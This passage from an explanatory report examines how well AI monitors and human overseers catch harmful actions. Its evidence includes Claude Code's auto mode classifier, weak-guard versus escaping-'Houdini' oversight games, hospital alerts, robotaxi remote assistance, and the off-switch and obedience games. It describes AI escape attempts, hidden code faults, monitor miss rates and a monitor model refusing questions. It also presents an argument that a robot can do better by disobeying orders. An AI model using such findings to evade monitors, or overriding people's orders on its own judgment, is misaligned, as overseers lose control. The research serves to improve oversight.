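More information about the surroundings also seems to have helped auto mode. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to test it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it details such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

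### How much weaker than the model can the monitor be?

The weaker approver in Wu and colleagues' test raised far fewer false alarms once it could see the effects, but it still let a third of the dangerous tasks end in harm. So a monitor needs some ability beyond seeing the effects. Operators would like to know how much, because the models they can trust are often weaker than the ones they want to monitor.

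Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between two kinds of player. A "guard" tries to catch or stop its opponent, a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. The researchers had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another, then gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win. If the guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

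1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning. A guard rated 200 points behind has a 24% chance, and one 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They proposed that the game rating is flat at low levels of general ability, where models can't play the game at all, and then rises in a straight line. It levels off once models play as well as the game allows, as it would for perfect players of noughts and crosses. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

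They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini was 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability:

| Game | The guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
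| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in stages if that improves the odds. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. Two stages that each have an 80% chance of success would give 64% overall. A single weak model overseeing the strongest one directly would do no better than the figures in the table, and might do worse.

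The result for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment had general ratings of 1,377 and 1,103, a gap of 274 points. The models were playing roles in simple games, and all of them are now old.

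The differences between the games are more informative than the exact percentages. In Debate and Wargames, a stronger opponent was hardly any harder to beat, so the guard's own ability mattered more than the gap between them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more faults that worked, but guards found those faults about as easily as working faults from weaker models. An operator therefore can't predict how well a monitor will do from the size of the gap without also knowing what the monitor has to detect.

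In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how well monitors use the evidence they have. Nine language models checked whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's information. Xu scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean answers approved, so random guessing scores 50%.

Xu first worked out the best score that any monitor could get from a single answer:

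balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½D

D measures how much answers with leaks differ from clean ones. It ranges from 0, when the two look exactly alike and even the best possible monitor can only guess, to 1, when they never look alike and a perfect score is possible.

In the easiest version of the test, D was 1 because every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where the customer had asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program with a list of the valid values scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do consistently better. The correlation between a model's general ability and its shortfall was 0.15, which could easily be chance.

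Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The same sentence made no difference when D was 0, as the formula predicts.

Xu also gave the monitors the result of a second run, in which another customer's data had changed, and a rule for comparing the two answers. With these they averaged 90.0%, but when they had to predict the second result themselves they scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. As in the test of Caper, running the system provided evidence that the monitor could not work out by reasoning.

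The lack of a clear link between monitoring performance and general ability is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter, because a correlation among nine models must reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The study could have missed a moderate advantage for stronger monitors. The task was also narrow, and its rule was simple once stated. Engels and colleagues' guards had to reason about an opponent's behaviour, and more capable guards generally did better. A weak monitor may be enough when someone can tell it exactly what to check and give it the evidence, but this is harder for a fault that nobody has thought of.

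Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind each product's monitor with a more capable one from the same company. Under the original, vague requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the second-stage questions. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so its false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

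## How reliably do people step in when an automatic system goes wrong?

Claude Code used to rely on its users to check most commands, and it still asks them to decide when auto mode has blocked too many. A user who could recognise a dangerous command may still approve it because the last fifty were harmless. How useful a person is as a monitor therefore depends on both what they know and whether they are paying attention at the right moment.

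### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared people to auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

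The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which were the ones that most needed a second check.

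Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. People probably read less carefully after dozens of harmless prompts, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, which would have ruled out this second explanation.

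The study measured only misses, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers. People might do better in their own work, where they would have more to lose, or they might do worse, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and may have been more careful than usual.

The setting also took away one of the user's main advantages, knowing what they meant. Someone working on their own project can often see at once that the agent has misread their instructions, a mistake that auto mode's classifier also tends to make. A tester doing an assigned task is less able to notice this. The study used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted, but Ji and colleagues found that auto mode does much worse when the danger depends on an unstated limit.

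Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as telling an audience, weeks before the company published its tests, that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points on identical commands. The gap is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than a person clicking through prompts.

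### Harm in real sessions

The evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

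At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode.

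The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. Suppose those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and that serious harm occurred only in flagged sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one.

### What a high approval rate means

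Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but careful users might approve just as many. Suppose two users each see 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and each rejects 300, which is an approval rate of 97%. A careful user might reject all 10 dangerous commands, along with 290 harmless ones that they didn't want for other reasons. A careless user who rejected prompts at random would have only about a one in four chance of catching even one of the 10.

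We can tell these users apart only if we know which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic planted the dangerous command in its study, so the study's result is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate is.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that people will push back when they have something substantial to judge. They may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the figure does not show that they read permission prompts less carefully than they should. Permission prompts were also mostly routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default asked for approval of every file edit and every shell command.

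Users' settings are better evidence that they had tired of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, which gave even attentive users no prompt to reject.

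### Dismissed warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors when a drug might cause an allergic reaction or interact badly with another drug. Doctors can usually dismiss the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

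These rates are as ambiguous as the 97% for Claude Code. The same review describes a large teaching hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admitted patient, and reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant. A doctor there could have dismissed 92% of alerts without making a mistake.

Some alerts are wrong because of how they were built. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify the medicines a new patient was taking at home. It goes off if the doctor opens the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished checking it. Another, about suicidal patients, relied on old entries in the patient's list of problems, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission.

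Detailed records suggest that clinicians often use judgment when they override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how quickly they break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts, but the rate depended heavily on the patient and the department:

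| Group | Share of alerts overridden |
|---|---|
| Patient had taken such drugs before | 60% |
| Patient had not | 4% |
| Patient breaks the drugs down poorly | 30% |
| Patient is less severely affected | 39% |
| Rheumatology | 57% |
| Emergency department | 4% |

The patient's history affected whether clinicians overrode an alert, which suggests they weren't dismissing alerts by reflex. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that clinicians were paying less attention to alerts over time. Their judgment may still have been wrong in some cases, since a patient who has taken a drug without trouble may not remain safe on it for years.

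People may also override an alert to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those overrides they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or discuss it with the patient. Some may have picked a reason just to close the alert, but it is sensible to repeat a doubtful measurement before changing a prescription.

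Experts have to review dismissed alerts one by one to find out how many dismissals were justified. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) did this and judged about 53% of overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides equally would therefore pressure doctors to follow allergy alerts they were right to ignore.

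Reviewing cases by hand is slow, so *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* checks alerts against records of the patient's earlier doses. If the patient has already tolerated the drug, the allergy alert is probably false. Hospital software could use the same records to suppress such alerts.

### Fewer and firmer alerts

The teaching hospital replaced its alert system with a more selective one, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Doctors accepted the new alerts more readily. If the new system kept all the significant alerts, doctors would still have received about four per admission, but among 12 alerts instead of 48. The review does not include a figure for how many significant alerts were lost, if any, so doctors may have missed some dangers that the old system would have shown them.

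A hospital can also make some alerts harder to dismiss than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* counted how often each level of alert stopped a prescription at one specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share | Alerts per prescription stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% | 1.03 |
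| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% | 1.8 |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% | 101 |

The reminders accounted for 42% of the alerts but just over 1% of the stopped prescriptions. They interrupted doctors about 100 times for each change, which may have made doctors less attentive to the warnings.

The alert level probably affected the result separately from how serious the problem was. Prescriptions for the wrong condition usually went through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. Mandatory alerts may also be hard to get past, in which case their 97% reflects the software's restrictions more than doctors' attention. The study recommends reserving mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take, and using warnings for doses and reminders for low-risk matters.

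### Drivers who have to take over

Someone supervising an automated car may need to do nothing for hours, and then have only seconds to act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. At a motorway speed of 108 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing another task they had to look at.

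An alarm gives the driver a chance to look up, but an automatic system that fails to detect its own mistake may not sound one. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

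The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver was a capable fallback but was not watching when needed, so better driving skills would not have helped.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver, but companies employ remote assistants to help when a car's software can't determine what to do. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and its competitors said that the assistants normally give advice, while the software keeps control of the car and can reject that advice. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

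Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that the cars send, such as whether a path around an obstacle is clear. They do not watch the cars for mistakes, so they may never learn of a danger that a car fails to detect. Waymo told Senator Markey that a reply usually takes seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Most requests may therefore be unnecessary, but they are harmless as long as the car can keep driving or wait safely.

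A person can also give wrong advice. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies that Markey questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

None of the seven would say how often their cars ask for help. Published figures can also mislead. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in over 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different things, since a car can ask a question without giving up control.

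Staffing limits how much help Waymo's cars can get. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. Even if every assistant were always busy, each ride would get less than two minutes of help on average. The cars must therefore do nearly all the driving without help, but a few seconds of advice could still be essential on many trips.

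### When every car asks at once

With 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, each assistant covers about 43. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Each assistant then has about 22 minutes of work an hour. If every car sends requests four times as often, the work rises to 86 minutes an hour, and the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but from about 5 pm the requests arrived much faster than usual and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer.

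Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The commission counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't continue without outside help, and the cars made 1,593 of these. In over 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo says that the total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help.

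Staff had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

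The fallback was competent to answer each question, since anyone who drives can easily decide whether a car can cross a quiet junction. The assistants failed because hundreds of cars needed them during the same few hours, and because a car that stopped to wait for an answer could block the road for others. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An assistant who deals with each car separately may have trouble clearing such a jam, since the cars have to move in the right order.

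Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. It now tells cars when an area has lost power, so they send fewer requests, and it has set up alerts for sudden increases. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted more staff as well. At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, he contrasted the 53-minute call with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Extra staff would help in any emergency, while the power-cut update helps only with the kind Waymo has already seen.

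A car that gets no reply also needs a safe way to wait. Aurora says its lorries must remain safe if an assistant doesn't respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. That November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

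### Making it worthwhile to pay attention

Most of what programmers, doctors and supervising drivers check turns out to be fine. Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and each prompt takes ten seconds to read. A user who never missed anything would spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command they caught. A user who caught only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, would spend about 20 hours per catch. Many users would reasonably decide to spend that time on something else.

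Reading a prompt for longer may not help if it leaves out information the person needs. A programmer may see a command but not which files it will delete, and a doctor may see an allergy warning that doesn't reflect the doses a patient has already tolerated. A remote assistant starts watching only after the situation has begun. A supervising driver is better placed to know what is happening but has far less time to act.

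An automatic filter can make each prompt a person reads more likely to concern a harmful action. In the earlier example with 100,000 checked actions, auto mode blocked 483, of which 83 were harmful. A person who reviewed only those blocked actions, at ten seconds each, would see a harmful one about once a minute. They might well stay alert, but they would never see the 17 harmful actions that the classifier let through.

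## Do decisions get better when people overrule the system?

Overruling an automatic system improves decisions only if the person mostly reverses ones the system got wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right. A person who reverses 100 of them at random will correct about 20 mistakes and spoil about 80 good decisions. To improve the total, more than half of the decisions they reverse must be mistakes, even though mistakes make up only a fifth of all the decisions.

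It is hard to count how often overruling the system makes a decision better and how often it makes one worse, because nobody sees what the system's choice would have led to. A judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court.

Three field studies got around this problem in different ways. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could depart from a risk score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers at 15 firms who could hire against the results of a job test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline staff after a software fault produced some wrong risk scores.

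| | Bail judges | Hiring managers | Hotline staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62 judges, 37,855 cases | 445 managers, about 91,000 hires | 11,802 calls |
| How often people overruled the system | 18% of cases | 22% of the possible exceptions | 34% of calls flagged for investigation |
| Result | More misconduct by released defendants | Hires left their jobs sooner | Staff overruled wrong flags more often than right ones |

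### Estimating what would have happened

The judges worked in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

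A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because fewer defendants are free to misbehave. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so how they would have behaved if released had to be estimated. The court rotated its judges, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group.

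By this method, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

These figures depend on extending the line correctly, although other ways of extending it gave similar results. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones, so a court could not easily use them to decide which judges should keep the power to overrule.

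The hiring managers filled low-skilled service jobs in which the typical worker stayed 99 days. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. They divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made.

For example, suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 18, the maximum, so the exception rate is 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study. An override rate in the usual sense would be the share of hires that went against the test, which here is one in three.

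Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Workers stayed about 6% less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between managers. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

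They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had picked ahead of them, and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the second difference was too uncertain to mean much. These applicants may have been better than the ones who were never hired, since the firms eventually wanted them.

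The data did not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down would wrongly count as an exception. The main result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this was less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers, but exceptions showed no sign of raising output per hour in the six firms that measured it.

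The hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool used county records to score each family from 1 to 20. It flagged the families with the highest risk of a child being removed from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Because of the fault, some of the records reached the tool as zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, so they could tell which had been wrong.

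Staff declined to investigate 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than at noticing mistaken flags. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

Among investigated families in the same range of scores, the social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had noticed real danger, although nobody knows what visits to the uninvestigated families would have found. The staff were also correcting a faulty tool, so the study does not show that they would have improved on one that worked properly.

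### What the person knows

The hotline staff had information that the faulty scores left out, because they heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well.

The judges had much less information to add. They usually decided from a written report, before hearing from the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the algorithm's score and most of the facts behind it, along with some facts the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness.

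The better judges seem to have used those extra facts well. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

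Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others that also suggests that extra information matters. Radiologists given an AI system's predictions were no more likely on average to reach the right decision unless they also received contextual information. The experiment avoids much of the difficulty of the field studies because researchers could compare decisions made with and without the predictions. But it tested how well people use advice, which is not quite the same as testing when they should overrule a system.

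People may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if things go wrong.

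Public scrutiny had a similar effect in a follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024). Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure made judges overrule the algorithm less often without noticeably improving their decisions.

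### Whether the person was better to begin with

If the fallback's competence matters, people should improve the system's decisions more when they are better at the task than the system is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

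The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the 370 results into standard deviations. A result of +0.5 means that people and AI together scored half a standard deviation higher than the comparison.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining person and AI |
|---|---|
| Against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better one, where the person was better | +0.46 |
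| Against the better one, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the combination beat both depended on which of them was better alone. Averaging can't explain the cases where it did, since an average of two performances is never better than the best one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

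| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that the two made mistakes independently and that people kept any answer they both gave. With the birds, exactly one of the two answers would be right for about 36% of the pictures. To reach 90% overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those cases. With the hotel reviews, they picked the right answer in only about 60% of such cases, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%.

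This is the most direct evidence that the fallback's competence matters, but the experiments where people were better involved different tasks from those where the AI was better, so some other difference between the tasks may explain part of the gap. People also gave an answer in every case, whereas a trusted fallback may take over only occasionally.

The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who is less accurate than the AI may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. In the earlier example where a harmful action subtracted 1,000, a person who prevented one such action could spoil hundreds of ordinary tasks and still be worth including.

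The experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Leaving out unusual results reduced this gap to 0.20.

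In the newer experiments, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled a different part of the job. This fits the idea that each should do what it does best, but the researchers didn't assign the arrangements at random across experiments, and they treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

### When a machine gains by letting people stop it

If people often make decisions worse, a machine built to serve them might have a reason to ignore them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would do better to let a person switch it off. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

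Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot calculates a 70% chance that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the bad actions.

If the person judges correctly only with probability r, they will sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Waiting is then worth

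0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 3

This is more than 4 when r is above 70%. The table shows how the robot's confidence changes the answer.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time | Wait for a person who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

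If the stakes are equal, the robot should wait when the person is more likely than the robot to be right, much as in learning to defer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game by giving the person a fixed chance of acting rationally.

The person doesn't need to be as accurate if a mistake would do more damage. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that was 95% confident should wait for anyone who was right more than about 66% of the time. A rather unreliable person can therefore be a useful check on a confident robot when the possible harm is large.

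Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve:

advantage of waiting = σ²k − |μ|C

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty. C is the chance that the person will go against what the robot would otherwise have done, and k is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value. If the person pressed the switch at random, k would be zero, and waiting for them could only lose value.

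The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and the person is more rational. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves this for several models of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is driving.

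Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that treats good evidence about a person's wishes as worthless will often choose badly. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful to the person.

### When obedience costs value

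An off switch only lets the person stop the robot. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a person who gives an order at every step, which the robot can follow or ignore. They proved that a robot with an accurate model of the person can do at least as well as one that always obeys, by working out what the person wants from all the orders so far. It can do better if the person sometimes gives a bad order.

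Suppose a woman always prefers coffee to tea but presses the wrong button one morning in five. A robot that always obeys her order brings the right drink 80% of the time. Another robot starts with no information about her taste but is given her correct error rate. Each order for coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each order for tea divides them by 4.

After eight orders for coffee and two for tea, the odds that she prefers coffee are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If she then orders tea, they fall to 1,024 to 1. The robot should still bring coffee, and it will almost certainly be right. If it always obeyed her, it would bring the wrong drink one time in five.

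Disobeying eventually brings a larger gain when the person makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to achieve it. If the woman pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, each order would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Milli and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations where the robot had to learn how much a person cared about ten features of each action.

### When the machine is wrong about people

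The case for disobedience depends on the robot having an accurate model of the person. Suppose the woman never presses the wrong button and wants tea on the one morning in five when she has a headache. Her orders look much the same as before. A robot whose model leaves out headaches will treat the orders for tea as mistakes and bring coffee every day. It will be right 80% of the time, while an obedient robot would always be right.

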